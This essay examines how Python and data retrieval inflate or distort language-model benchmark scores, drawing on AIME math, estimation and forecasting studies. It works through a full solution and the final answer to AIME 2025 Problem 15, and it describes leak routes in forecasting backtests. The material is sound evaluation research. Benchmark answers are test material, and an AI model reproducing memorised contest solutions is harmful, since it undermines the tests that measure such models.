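$$(3k \pm 1)^3 = 27k^3 \pm 27k^2 + 9k \pm 1$$

If none of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, the sum of their cubes is 1 or 3 away from a multiple of 9. If exactly two are multiples of 3, the sum is 1 away. A multiple of 2,187 is also a multiple of 9, so either exactly one of the numbers is a multiple of 3 or all three are.

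**Exactly one multiple of 3.** Suppose it is $c$. There are 243 choices for $c$ and 486 choices for $a$, and $b^3$ must then leave the same remainder as $-a^3 - c^3$. The main step is to show that exactly one $b$ does this. Take two numbers $x$ and $y$ that aren't multiples of 3. Their cubes leave the same remainder only if 2,187 divides

$$x^3 - y^3 = (x - y)\left((x - y)^2 + 3xy\right)$$

For that to happen, the cubes must both be one more than a multiple of 9 or both be one less, so $x - y$ is a multiple of 3. Then $(x - y)^2$ is a multiple of 9, while $3xy$ is a multiple of 3 but not of 9. The second bracket therefore contains exactly one factor of 3, so $x - y$ must contain the other six and be a multiple of 729. This is impossible for two different numbers between 1 and 729.

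The 486 numbers therefore have cubes with 486 different remainders. Only 486 of the remainders below 2,187 are one away from a multiple of 9, so each of them occurs exactly once. The remainder that $b^3$ needs is one of these, because $c^3$ is a multiple of 27 and $a^3$ is one away from a multiple of 9. So each choice of $a$ and $c$ allows exactly one $b$. Any of the three numbers could be the multiple of 3, which gives

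$$3 \times 243 \times 486 = 2 \cdot 3^{11} = 354{,}294$$

If all three numbers are multiples of 3, we can write them as $a = 3x$, $b = 3y$ and $c = 3z$, with $x$, $y$ and $z$ at most 243. The sum of the cubes is $27(x^3 + y^3 + z^3)$, so $x^3 + y^3 + z^3$ must be a multiple of 81. Adding 27 to $x$ doesn't change the remainder of $x^3$ on division by 81, so each number up to 27 represents nine numbers up to 243. The count is $9^3 = 729$ times the number of triples up to 27 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 81.

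This is the original problem with smaller numbers. Triples with exactly one multiple of 3 number $3 \times 9 \times 18 = 486$, by the same argument as before. For triples with three multiples of 3, dividing each number by 3 leaves numbers up to 9 whose cubes must add up to a multiple of 3. A number and its cube leave the same remainder on division by 3, so the first two can be anything and the last has three possible values, giving $9 \times 9 \times 3 = 243$. The smaller problem has $486 + 243 = 729$ solutions, and this case contributes

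$$729 \times 729 = 531{,}441$$

The total is $354{,}294 + 531{,}441 = 885{,}735$, as the script found.

The hand solution depends on three ideas: taking cubes modulo 9, proving that $b$ is unique, and noticing that the remaining case is a smaller version of the same problem. A model with Python needs none of these and only has to see that remainders are enough. In a fast language, a plain triple loop would work even without that observation.

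### Epoch AI's case against Python

xAI reported higher scores for its model Grok 4 on the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) when the model had Python. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* (2025), which xAI paid for but did not edit, told readers to disregard those scores. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The writers of these contests designed the problems for people to solve by hand.
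2. They didn't intend the problems to stay difficult for someone who can run code. Problem 15 had defeated every model in the results Epoch AI used, yet a Python script solves it easily.
3. A contest score is informative only if the problems keep the difficulty that made them worth setting.
4. Scores with Python on these contests are therefore not a suitable measure of mathematical ability.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of Problem 15 but applies unevenly to the other problems. For example, Problem 9 on the same paper is to find where the parabola $y = x^2 - 4$ meets its image after a 60-degree rotation about the origin. Models already solve this reliably in text, so an interpreter helps little.

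The disagreement is over the third premise, which Epoch AI leaves unstated, that the construct is the kind of mathematical skill the contest rewards in people. Taking Python away doesn't force a model to use that skill. On Problem 9, a clever contestant can replace the rotation with a reflection and then only has to find where a line meets the parabola. The frontier models instead worked through the algebra to an equation of degree four and solved it. On an HMMT problem about a random line through a hexagon, the reference solution builds up from triangles and rectangles, while Grok 4 used a quadruple integral. Epoch AI calls this style "grinding" and found it in every model.

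The text-only condition on these contests therefore partly tests whether a model can carry out a long derivation without a mistake. That is still worth measuring, and allowing Python would remove much of that test. Problem 15 was near the limit of what models could do in mid-2025. Grok 4 answered it correctly twice when Epoch AI sampled it 100 times without tools. GPT-5 did much better soon afterwards. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5 averaged 69% on the four problems in positions 14 and 15 of the two 2025 papers and solved each at least once in four attempts.

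OpenAI (2025) had made part of the same argument about its own results a few months earlier, when it announced o3 and o4-mini in April. It reported that with a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME and o3 scored 98.4%. It acknowledged that having a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam and warned against comparing these results with those of models without tools. It presented the 99.5% as an example of how well o4-mini uses its tools.

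The two organisations agree that Python makes the exam easier, but they differ on whether the score is worth publishing. OpenAI's reason for publishing it depends on treating it as a measure of tool use rather than of the reasoning the exam was written to test. But 99.5% is not very informative about tool use, because an exam this easy with Python can't distinguish good users of Python from excellent ones.

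### Real users have computers

One reply to Epoch AI is that people who use a language model for mathematics nearly always have a computer too, so a test without one is artificial. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, argues that tests should match the conditions in which people will use models. It lists limited tool use as one of MathArena's shortcomings.

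This is a good argument for testing models with tools, but a weaker one for doing so with the AIME. Very few users need the answer to an AIME problem. The exam is useful as a proxy for harder work, and contest writers chose the problems because they are difficult to solve by hand. Once a model can run code, there is no particular reason to expect its score on these problems to predict how well it will do on a research calculation.

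### Choosing the program is also reasoning

On some problems, finding a workable program takes real mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) barred tools from most contests but allowed code on Project Euler, an online collection of mathematical problems written for people who program. Models could run Python or C++ up to 20 times per problem. GPT-5 solved 55% of 20 recent problems and o4-mini 43.75%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 16.25% and 12.5%.

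o4-mini scored 99.5% on the AIME with Python but less than 50% on Project Euler with code. Running code makes a problem easy when the hard part is the computation, or finding an insight that avoids it, but it doesn't make mathematics easy in general.

The size of the numbers can decide which kind of problem it is. Suppose Problem 15 had used $3^{30}$ and $3^{31}$ instead of $3^6$ and $3^7$. The script would have to tally about 206 trillion cubes, which is out of reach for an ordinary sandbox. The hand solution hardly changes. If $f(k)$ is the number of triples up to $3^k$ whose cubes add up to a multiple of $3^{k+1}$, the argument above gives, for $k$ greater than 3,

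$$f(k) = 2 \cdot 3^{2k-1} + 729\, f(k-3)$$

Repeating this step leads to $f(30) = 21 \cdot 3^{59}$.

A model with Python could still find the answer without the argument, by running the script for $k = 3$, 6 and 9, getting $3 \cdot 3^5$, $5 \cdot 3^{11}$ and $7 \cdot 3^{17}$, and guessing the pattern. That takes some skill, and mathematicians often begin this way. But the guess would get full marks on an exam that grades only the answer, even if the model had not worked out why the pattern holds.

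### Comparisons with human contestants

Human results are the strongest reason to keep Python out of these contests. Balunovic and colleagues report that the top 1% of participants scored 84.4% on the 2025 AIME and 66.8% on the HMMT. GPT-5 scored 95.0% and 88.3% without tools. The median AIME contestant has historically answered 4 to 6 of the 15 questions correctly, or 27% to 40%, according to Vals AI's leaderboard page, *AIME*.

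It would be misleading to compare o4-mini's 99.5%, achieved with Python, to the students' 84.4%, because the students had no computer. Many of them could have written the script for Problem 15. A fair comparison would need scores from students who also had Python, which these studies don't include.

The text-only comparison doesn't fully follow the human rules either. Epoch AI points out that time pressure is a large part of the challenge for people, who have to spot the right approach quickly and carry it out correctly the first time. It thinks an HMMT contestant probably wouldn't have had time to finish Grok 4's integral. GPT-5's lead over the top 1% therefore shows that it gets more of these problems right, but not that it would win under the same constraints.

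### Where contest scores stand in 2026

The argument about Python on the AIME has lost most of its practical importance, because the best models now answer nearly every question correctly without it. Vals AI ran models eight times on each of the 2024 and 2025 exams with a prompt that only asked them to reason step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13% in April 2026, so Python could add at most 1.9 points to its score. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports 97% for GPT-5.5 on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 HMMT, and calls such contests saturated.

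Harder tests of final answers leave models a little more room to improve. Apex consists of 12 problems from 2025 contests that no model could solve when MathArena collected them. By May 2026, the best score had reached 80%. Contests that require a written proof avoid much of the dispute, since a script's output is not normally a proof. But scores on these contests are also nearing the maximum. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 paper.

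### Right answers with missing steps

Grading only the final answer can hide a bad argument, whether a person or a model produced it. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15*, a wiki page where users post solutions, includes an attempt that one user got from ChatGPT. It concludes that there are $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ triples, which would be right if the sums of cubes were spread evenly over all 2,187 remainders, but they aren't. A simple program showed that the count was too small by a factor of five, so the posted solution multiplies it by 5 and takes the last three digits, 735, as the answer. Someone later noted that nothing justifies the multiplication.

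In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested whether access to Python makes such gaps more common. They use "tool-induced myopia" for cases where a model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute, even though it calls the tool correctly and the code runs. The term doesn't cover using Python for an exact calculation inside a complete argument.

One of their examples concerns a chess piece on a 7 × 7 board that moves like a king but can't move straight up or down its column. It starts in a corner and may not revisit a square. With Python available, o4-mini correctly answered that the piece can visit at most 43 squares. To show that a 43-square path exists, it appealed to a computer search "or an easy hand-drawn" zigzag, and to show that no path could be longer, it only referred vaguely to counting. The short argument it left out is that every move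 changes the column by one, so the piece alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the piece can visit at most 22 in the odd columns, for a total of 43.

In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It ran a search up to some limit, found the three correct sets and took this as strong evidence that there were no others. One more line would have turned the search into a proof. If the smallest number is $n$, each product is at least $n(n+1)$ and at most $(n+4)(n+5)$, so

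$$2n(n+1) \le (n+4)(n+5)$$

This fails for every $n$ above 9, so a search from 1 to 9 is enough to answer the question. The code was a good way to do that search.

### How Fatahi Bayat and colleagues measured it

The test set, PYMATH, contains 1,679 competition problems for which Python should be helpful but not sufficient. Most of them, 1,448, come from Omni-MATH, and only 13 come from the AIME. The researchers used GPT-5 to pick the problems, and a problem like the cubes question, which a script solves outright, is the kind it was supposed to leave out. They held back 1,000 problems for the evaluation and tested seven models with and without their developers' own code interpreters, using four measures:

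- Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- Win rate compares a model's solution with Python to the same model's solution without it. GPT-5 scores both for errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic, and the solution with fewer errors wins.
- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 can't find in the model's solution.
- Step accuracy comes from a smaller model trained on about 800,000 annotated steps of mathematical working, which judges whether each step is sound.

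The last three apply only to solutions with the right final answer, so they measure the quality of the working separately from success. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without Python, then with it.

| Model | Final answers correct (%) | Win rate (%) | Steps missing (%) | Step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0, 28.7 | 58.6, 41.4 | 45.7, 49.9 | 93.0, 88.9 |
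| GPT-4.1 | 24.6, 27.0 | 54.4, 45.6 | 48.1, 49.9 | 88.6, 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1, 64.4 | 49.0, 50.9 | 45.5, 47.6 | 73.6, 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5, 71.9 | 56.0, 44.0 | 38.8, 43.8 | 57.5, 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3, 25.1 | 52.7, 47.3 | 54.2, 56.6 | 65.0, 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4, 45.7 | 54.6, 45.4 | 40.2, 40.9 | 81.5, 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0, 40.5 | 41.3, 58.6 | 50.9, 52.8 | 77.9, 57.8 |
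| Average | 37.8, 43.3 | 52.4, 47.6 | 46.2, 48.8 | 76.7, 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points but worsened the working on the other three measures. All seven models left out more of the reference steps with Python, which was the most consistent result, though the increase averaged only 2.6 points. A missing step isn't always a flaw, since a valid solution can use different steps from the reference.

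The two models that gained most from Python don't fit the pattern well. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, yet GPT-5 slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with Python to those without, and clearly preferred Opus 4's solutions with Python. The paper's summary reports the 19.3-point gain alongside a finding that solutions without tools win up to 41.5% more often. The second figure matches the results for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without Python and 41.4% with it, a gap of 17.2 points, but that model's accuracy fell slightly with Python. No single model had both a large gain in accuracy and a large loss in the comparison of solutions.

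### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by the number of tool calls: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. For most models, solutions with more calls had more missing steps and lower step accuracy, and they lost more often to the solution without Python. The trend sometimes reversed in the highest group, which contained few solutions. The length and complexity of the code made no clear difference.

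This fits with models replacing reasoning with computation, but it doesn't establish that calling Python makes the reasoning worse. Models probably call Python more often on hard problems, where they would be more likely to skip steps anyway. Comparing two solutions to the same problem removes some of this effect, though the gap between them could still grow with difficulty. Differences between models also count against a simple link, since Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, and its solutions with Python did best in the comparisons.

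The types of error changed as we would expect if models were offloading work to Python. With Python, models made fewer mistakes in algebra and arithmetic. But errors of logic, unsupported assumptions and wrong strategies became more common for nearly all models, and fewer solutions were free of errors. Running code can prevent calculation mistakes, but it doesn't correct a model that treats 50 successful checks as proof of a general statement.

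### How far to trust a model as judge

GPT-5 chose the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the models tested. Each comparison is between two solutions from the same model, so favouritism by GPT-5 towards its own writing is a smaller risk than a preference for one style of solution. A judge that favours long prose derivations would mark down solutions that refer to a program's output, even where the program did legitimate work.

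To check the problem selection, two of the researchers labelled only 40 problems, and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of those it had called helpful but not sufficient. At that rate, about 400 of the 1,679 problems may not belong in the set. The researchers did not do a similar check of GPT-5's win rates against human graders across the whole test.

Evidence from other graders is mixed. When MathArena had models grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5.4's average scores were within a point of the final human-reviewed ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, compared with 47.0% after review. Model judges can evidently grade proofs very well, but one judge's reliability is weak evidence of another's.

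Some of the differences could also be due to chance. GPT-4.1 answered only about a quarter of the 1,000 problems correctly, so its 54.4% to 45.6% split is based on at most about 250 comparisons. By a rough calculation, only GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have win rates clearly different from 50%, and the result for Opus 4 favours Python. Random mistakes by the judge would pull every win rate towards 50%, so the true differences could be larger than those in the table.

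The researchers themselves read the ten solutions from each model that looked worst on the automatic measures, and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the problem exists, but it can't show how common it is, because the sample contained only the most suspicious cases. The researchers also had no matching sample of solutions written without Python, and those solutions can skip steps too.

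The measures also apply only to what a model writes down. OpenAI's reasoning models don't show their full working, so a short solution from GPT-5 may leave out steps the model took. An experiment with GPT-4.1, which has no hidden reasoning, suggests that the wording of the prompt matters too. The researchers added one sentence telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. When GPT-5 compared the new solutions with the original Python-assisted ones, it chose the new ones 52.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored with no tool.

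Training worked better than the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions with full derivations over versions with the same answers that were rewritten to rely on the code's output. Accuracy with Python rose to 27.6%, the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and GPT-5 chose the new solutions 58.2% of the time. But step accuracy fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so the model may have learned to write out more steps without making each one more reliable.

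## When the model retrieves data instead of modelling

The script for Problem 15 still had to compute its answer. On questions about the real world, a program can sometimes skip even that step and read the answer from an existing table.

### The longest day in Oslo

Suppose a test asks how many hours of daylight Oslo gets on its longest day. A model with no tools can work this out from geometry. At latitude $\varphi$, when the sun is overhead at latitude $\delta$, the length of the day in hours is

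$$D = \frac{2}{15}\arccos(-\tan\varphi\,\tan\delta)$$

with the angle in degrees. Oslo is at 59.91° north, and on the longest day $\delta$ equals the tilt of the Earth's axis, 23.44°, so the answer comes to about 18.5 hours. This is modelling. The model picks a mechanism, makes some assumptions and derives a result, though it also has to work out the tangents and the arccosine in text.

With Python, the model can write the same formula and offload its evaluation to the interpreter. The modelling hasn't changed, and the answer is still 18.5.

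The model could also retrieve the answer from a table of sunrise and sunset times, which would give about 18.8 hours. This answer is better because such tables count the day from when the sun's upper edge appears and allow for the atmosphere bending light. A model that reads the table doesn't need to know either fact. A model that knows both can correct its formula and also get 18.8, so you can't tell from the answer alone which method the model used.

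Some calls to specialised packages are harder to classify. Astral, a Python package, calculates sunrise times and includes the coordinates of many cities. A model that uses it to get the sunrise time in Oslo hasn't looked up the answer, but it hasn't specified the calculation either, because the package's developers did the modelling. If a test is meant to measure modelling, it makes sense to count this call as retrieval.

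A model may also reproduce a figure it memorized in training. It can do this with or without tools, so memorization raises both scores and should have little effect on the tool gain.

### Where the data gets in

The harness normally runs a model's code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer. Data can still reach the code in several ways:

- Installed packages often contain tables as well as functions. SciPy, a scientific package, includes a list of physical constants, and the machine-learning package scikit-learn comes with several small datasets, one of them with measurements from 442 diabetes patients.
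- Files in the sandbox may include attachments that the question needs, but also leftovers from an earlier question or part of the benchmark itself.
- Network connections give access to search engines, statistical agencies and company databases.

Cutting network access blocks only the last of these routes, and the diabetes table still loads offline. It may not block even that route completely, because a sandbox that can install new packages can still receive data, and some packages exist mainly to distribute datasets. If a tool condition is described as "Python without internet access", readers also need to know which packages and files were available, and whether each question started with a clean disk.

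### What OpenEstimate scores

Whether stored data matters depends on the question. It would matter a great deal on OpenEstimate (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well models estimate quantities they are unlikely to have seen.

The benchmark has 178 such quantities, drawn from NHANES (a US health survey), Glassdoor (a job site) and PitchBook (a database of company finances). A typical one is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a given level. Renda and colleagues chose the conditions at random, up to three per question, so that the exact figure would probably not appear in any published text. A model with good general knowledge can still use reasoning to estimate it.

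The model answers with a probability distribution instead of a single number. It chooses a shape, such as a bell curve, and sets the centre and spread. The scoring then covers two things. Accuracy depends on how far the centre is from the true value. To compare kilograms with dollars, the researchers divide the model's average error by the average error of an estimate based on five random rows of the dataset:

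$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{average error of the model}}{\text{average error from five rows}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the model's knowledge is worth more than five rows of data.

Calibration is whether the model's stated uncertainty matches how often it is wrong. One measure that penalises both bad estimates and badly chosen spreads is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

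$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbb{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability the model gives to values up to $x$, and $y$ is the true value. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(x \ge y)$ is 0 below the true value and 1 from there on, which is what $F$ would look like if the model were certain and correct. Lower scores are better. If the true average weight is 90 kg, four bell curves would score as follows:

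| Centre (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 5 | 1.17 |
| 85 | 5 | 3.01 |
| 85 | 1 | 4.44 |

A narrow curve scores best if its centre is right and worst if its centre is wrong, so the model scores better on average when the curve's width reflects its uncertainty.

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, did about as well as an estimate from 5 rows of data, and some did much worse. The next table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from 5 or 30 rows. The last column gives the result when Renda and colleagues combined the model's distribution with the same rows.

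| Dataset | Rows | Model beats rows (%) | Model plus rows beats rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor | 5 | 37.0 | 71.4 |
| Glassdoor | 30 | 8.7 | 70.5 |
| PitchBook | 5 | 50.8 | 69.6 |
| PitchBook | 30 | 50.8 | 81.6 |
| NHANES | 5 | 74.3 | 70.4 |
| NHANES | 30 | 37.8 | 50.4 |

On the health survey, the model's knowledge helped alongside five rows of data but made no difference with 30. It remained useful on PitchBook, probably because a few huge deals can distort the average of a small sample.

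### If the model could load the survey

Renda and colleagues tested the models without retrieval. Suppose instead that a model had Python and the NHANES file. It could answer a question about adults over 40 with diabetes in two lines:

```python
group = survey[(survey.diabetes == 1) & (survey.age > 40)]
print(group.weight.mean())
```

The benchmark defines the true value as the average of these same rows, so the error would be zero. The best distribution would be a spike at that value, with a CRPS of zero, and the model would have no uncertainty to judge. A mild form of this problem affected the researchers' own row-based estimates. They left these out of one calibration chart because larger samples from the same dataset almost always put the true value near the middle of the distribution.

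The test would still measure useful data-handling skills, because the model would have to find the right columns, interpret their codes, deal with missing entries and keep the units straight. But the score would no longer provide much evidence of how well the model estimates under uncertainty. The test might also penalise good practice. NHANES deliberately oversamples some groups and supplies weights to correct for this, while the benchmark's published procedure takes a plain average. A model that used the weights properly to estimate the figure for all US adults could get a slightly different number and lose points.

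Giving the model Python without the survey would be much fairer. The model may describe a skewed quantity, such as company funding, with a lognormal curve, whose centre has to be entered as a logarithm. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 for a median of 30 dollars, instead of $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$, puts the median at about 10 trillion dollars. An interpreter would catch that kind of mistake, and the model would still have to do the estimating.

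### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Forecasting future events seems to avoid this problem because nobody can look up outcomes that haven't happened yet. Waiting for those outcomes is slow, so researchers often backtest by asking about past events and letting the model see only information from before a chosen date.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *FORECASTGYM*, tested whether search engines' date filters keep out results that reveal the outcomes of past events. They collected search results for 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After the events, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of the questions with the filters on. A language model that knew the outcomes then judged whether the new results revealed them.

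They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

The table shows the average score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 60 questions with each set of results. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

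| Search results | Questions with the outcome revealed (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, collected before the event | 10 | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered by date afterwards | 43 | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered by date afterwards | 60 | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered by date afterwards | 92 | 0.080 |

A score of 0.224 is what a forecaster would get by always putting 53% on the outcome that occurred. A score of 0.080 corresponds to 72%. The model hadn't become better at forecasting, since only the search results had changed. (The 10% for results collected before the event mostly reflects facts that were already public, along with some false alarms by the judge.)

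The filters fail because the date on a page is weak evidence of when someone last changed it. A preview of a football match may keep its original date after the site has replaced the text with the final score. Exa's filter removed every result it dated after the cutoff, but 61% of its results had no date and got through.

Given evidence collected before the events, five models scored between 0.208 and 0.244 across all the settled questions. The market price scored 0.176, so a backtest score of 0.080 should arouse suspicion. Without any evidence, the models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, worse than always answering 50%, so legitimate retrieval helped them a good deal. It improved Gemini's score by 0.082, while switching from Tavily's early results to Exa's later ones improved it by 0.144 on the smaller set of questions.

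A model can have the right record and still use it badly. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the probability between 43% and 60%, compared with 6% for the market. Tao and colleagues attribute part of the models' largest shortfalls to this kind of misreading, and nearly three times as much to public information that the search had missed. They could separate the two because every model read the same saved results. If each model had searched for itself, a better score could have come from better searching, better reasoning or a leak.

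### Leaks that a date filter can't stop

Even when a page is correctly dated, a search engine can reveal information from the future by returning that page because of later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018. The city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Saving search results before the event, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

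The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A backtest run in 2025 can include this question only if the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In two existing sets of forecasting questions, they found that at least 3.8% and 10% needed no forecasting for reasons like this. Such deductions don't require tools, so they raise the text-only score too.

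Many test questions also come from sites where people have already published their forecasts. A model that finds those forecasts can match human accuracy by copying them. Copying may be sensible, but concluding from it that the model forecasts as well as people do would be circular.

### A forecast that bypasses the language model

A forecasting system can also score well on questions where the language model contributes nothing. *AGENTIC FORECASTING WITH STRUCTURED LINGUISTIC BELIEFS* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro in a ReAct-style loop to search the web and fetch past share prices, economic statistics and market odds. For questions about temperatures at French weather stations, the system skips the language model and submits a statistical estimate.

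One of these questions asked whether Mont-de-Marsan would be warmer on 24 January 2026 than on 26 October 2025, when the temperature averaged 11.7 °C. The program collects all earlier readings from within ten days of 24 January, usually about 270 over 14 years. If $k$ of the $n$ readings are above 11.7 °C, its forecast is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 2}$$

With 30 warmer days out of 270, for example, the forecast would be 31/272, or about 11%.

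This is a reasonable method, and Murphy used it because the language model handled the seasonal data badly. On the Brier index, which is $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$ and gives 50 for always forecasting 50%, the estimate scored 59.1. Cassi, a leading rival system, scored 51.0 on the same source. But the 8-point lead is not evidence about Gemini, because the data came from an archive and Murphy supplied the modelling.

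On other questions the language model did make the forecast, though how much the data helped varied. The system scored at chance on share prices (49.6) despite having their full history, because past prices are a poor guide to whether a share will rise. On questions from prediction markets and similar sites, it scored 83.8. Submitting the crowd's own forecast, which the system had been given, would have scored 81.5, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of what the system got right on those questions was therefore already in the crowd's forecast.

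Murphy's safeguards against leaks went well beyond a simple date filter. The system also cut off every data series at the forecast date, blocked sites likely to show the outcome, and used a second language model to discard search results that mentioned later events. In an audit of half the questions, another model flagged only 21 of the nearly 1,400 remaining results (1.5%), but these were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search. Agencies also often revise economic figures months later, so a data series that ends on the forecast date may still contain numbers that nobody had at the time.

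### When the code does the modelling

A language model with access to Python can still do its own modelling. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) describes SciExplorer, an agent running on GPT-5 that has to work out the laws of an unknown physical system. Nothing it can load contains the answer. The agent chooses starting conditions, watches a simulation and then submits a program that should reproduce the system's behaviour.

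Suppose the hidden system is a weight on a spring, with friction and a regular push. The agent may notice in a plot that the motion first decays and then settles into a steady rhythm. That suggests an equation of the form

$$\ddot{x} = -kx - c\dot{x} + F\cos(\omega t)$$

where $x$ is the position, $k$ the stiffness of the spring, $c$ the friction, and $F$ and $\omega$ the strength and frequency of the push. The agent then writes code to find the values of these four constants that best match the measured motion. It simulates the result and compares it with the experiments, and if they disagree it revises the equation.

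Nägele and Marquardt tested a GPT-5 agent without its coding tool on two systems, a driven oscillator of this kind and a particle pulled towards an off-centre point. The agent could still run experiments and plot the results. It sometimes recognised the right kind of equation from the plots, but it could not fit the equation to many measurements and consistently failed to get accurate constants. Two systems are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the interpreter does the calculating and the model does the rest.

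Some of the agent's success on familiar systems probably comes from recalling a known law and fitting its constants. GPT-5 can recall the standard equations of physics, and the agent did worse on systems that don't resemble them. It found only approximate solutions for one wave equation with an artificial term that has no physical meaning.

An agent can also use code to match data closely without finding the mechanism behind it. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 26 research problems, such as explaining how ice shelves flow, and scores both their predictions and the scientific insights that their explanations support. GPT-6 Astra nearly matched the human solutions on predictions (47.4% to 48.8%) but scored far lower on insights (29.4% to 69.7%). Part of the human lead on insights is built in, because the questions draw on what human researchers had already found. But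 in one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched the data, then presented the adjusted values as the explanation.

### Looking things up is part of the job

One objection to treating retrieval as a problem is that penalising models for it would reward worse work. An epidemiologist who needs the average weight of adults with diabetes should open the survey rather than guess, and a model that loads the file is doing the same.

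This is right if the test is meant to measure whether a model can get a correct figure to a user. But Renda and colleagues intend OpenEstimate for cases where no table exists, such as when an analyst has to judge the market for a new company's product. They use the survey only because it lets them check the answers. A model that loads the survey will do very well on the benchmark but may be no better at sizing that market. The same problem arises in forecasting. Looking up past prices is part of a forecaster's work, but a model can look up the outcome only because the test takes place after the event.

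Evaluators can allow some retrieval and rule out the rest. Geng and colleagues let agents search the web, as any scientist would, but blocked the original publications behind each problem and the literature sites that reproduce them. They note that the models may still have seen this research in training. Blocking also works only for the sites on the list, and it has to cover published answer keys as well as papers.

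### Changing the facts

Researchers can test whether a tool gain depends on stored data by changing the question so that no record fits it. The Oslo question could ask how long the longest day would be if the Earth's axis were tilted by 20° instead of 23.44°. The same formula gives 17.2 hours, or 17.5 with corrections for the atmosphere and the sun's width. No table of sunrise times gives either number as the length of Oslo's longest day. A model that answers 18.8 has used the recorded value for the actual tilt.

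A lower score on altered questions isn't enough to show retrieval, because unfamiliar questions may be harder for other reasons, as SciExplorer's results suggest. It is better to run both versions with and without tools and compare the gains:

$$G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{altered}}$$

Suppose Python raises a model's score from 40% to 85% on the original questions, a gain of 45 points. If it raises the score on the altered questions from 30% to 72%, the gain is nearly the same, at 42 points, and the code is mostly calculating. If the altered score rises only from 30% to 35%, the gain is 5 points, and about 40 points of the original gain seem to depend on stored data.

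GSM-Hard was a test of this kind, though Gao and colleagues built it for another purpose. Python improved results much more on the altered problems than on the originals, which is hard to explain by retrieval.

The check needs questions whose answers follow from the stated facts, so it suits physics, engineering and finance. It doesn't suit OpenEstimate, because nobody knows the average weight of an imaginary population unless the question specifies it. OpenEstimate's random conditions also make answers harder to look up, but only because it's unlikely that anyone has published the figure. A model that has the raw data can still calculate it. For forecasts, the only real equivalent is to ask the question before the event happens.

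### Sorting the tool calls

The other check is to read what the code did. As a practical rule, a call is offloading if a bare interpreter, with no data files or extra packages, could have produced the same output from the numbers the model typed in. The daylight formula passes this test, but the sunrise table and the call to Astral don't. A simple program can flag most calls that might fail by searching the logs for file reads, network requests and functions known to contain data.

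Some calls both retrieve data and model it, as when one script loads a table of temperatures and fits a curve to it. Counting the questions on which a stored value determined the answer is therefore more informative than counting calls. Models also write remembered facts into their code, such as 23.44 degrees for the Earth's tilt. A model could recall that value without Python, so this shouldn't count as retrieval through the tool.

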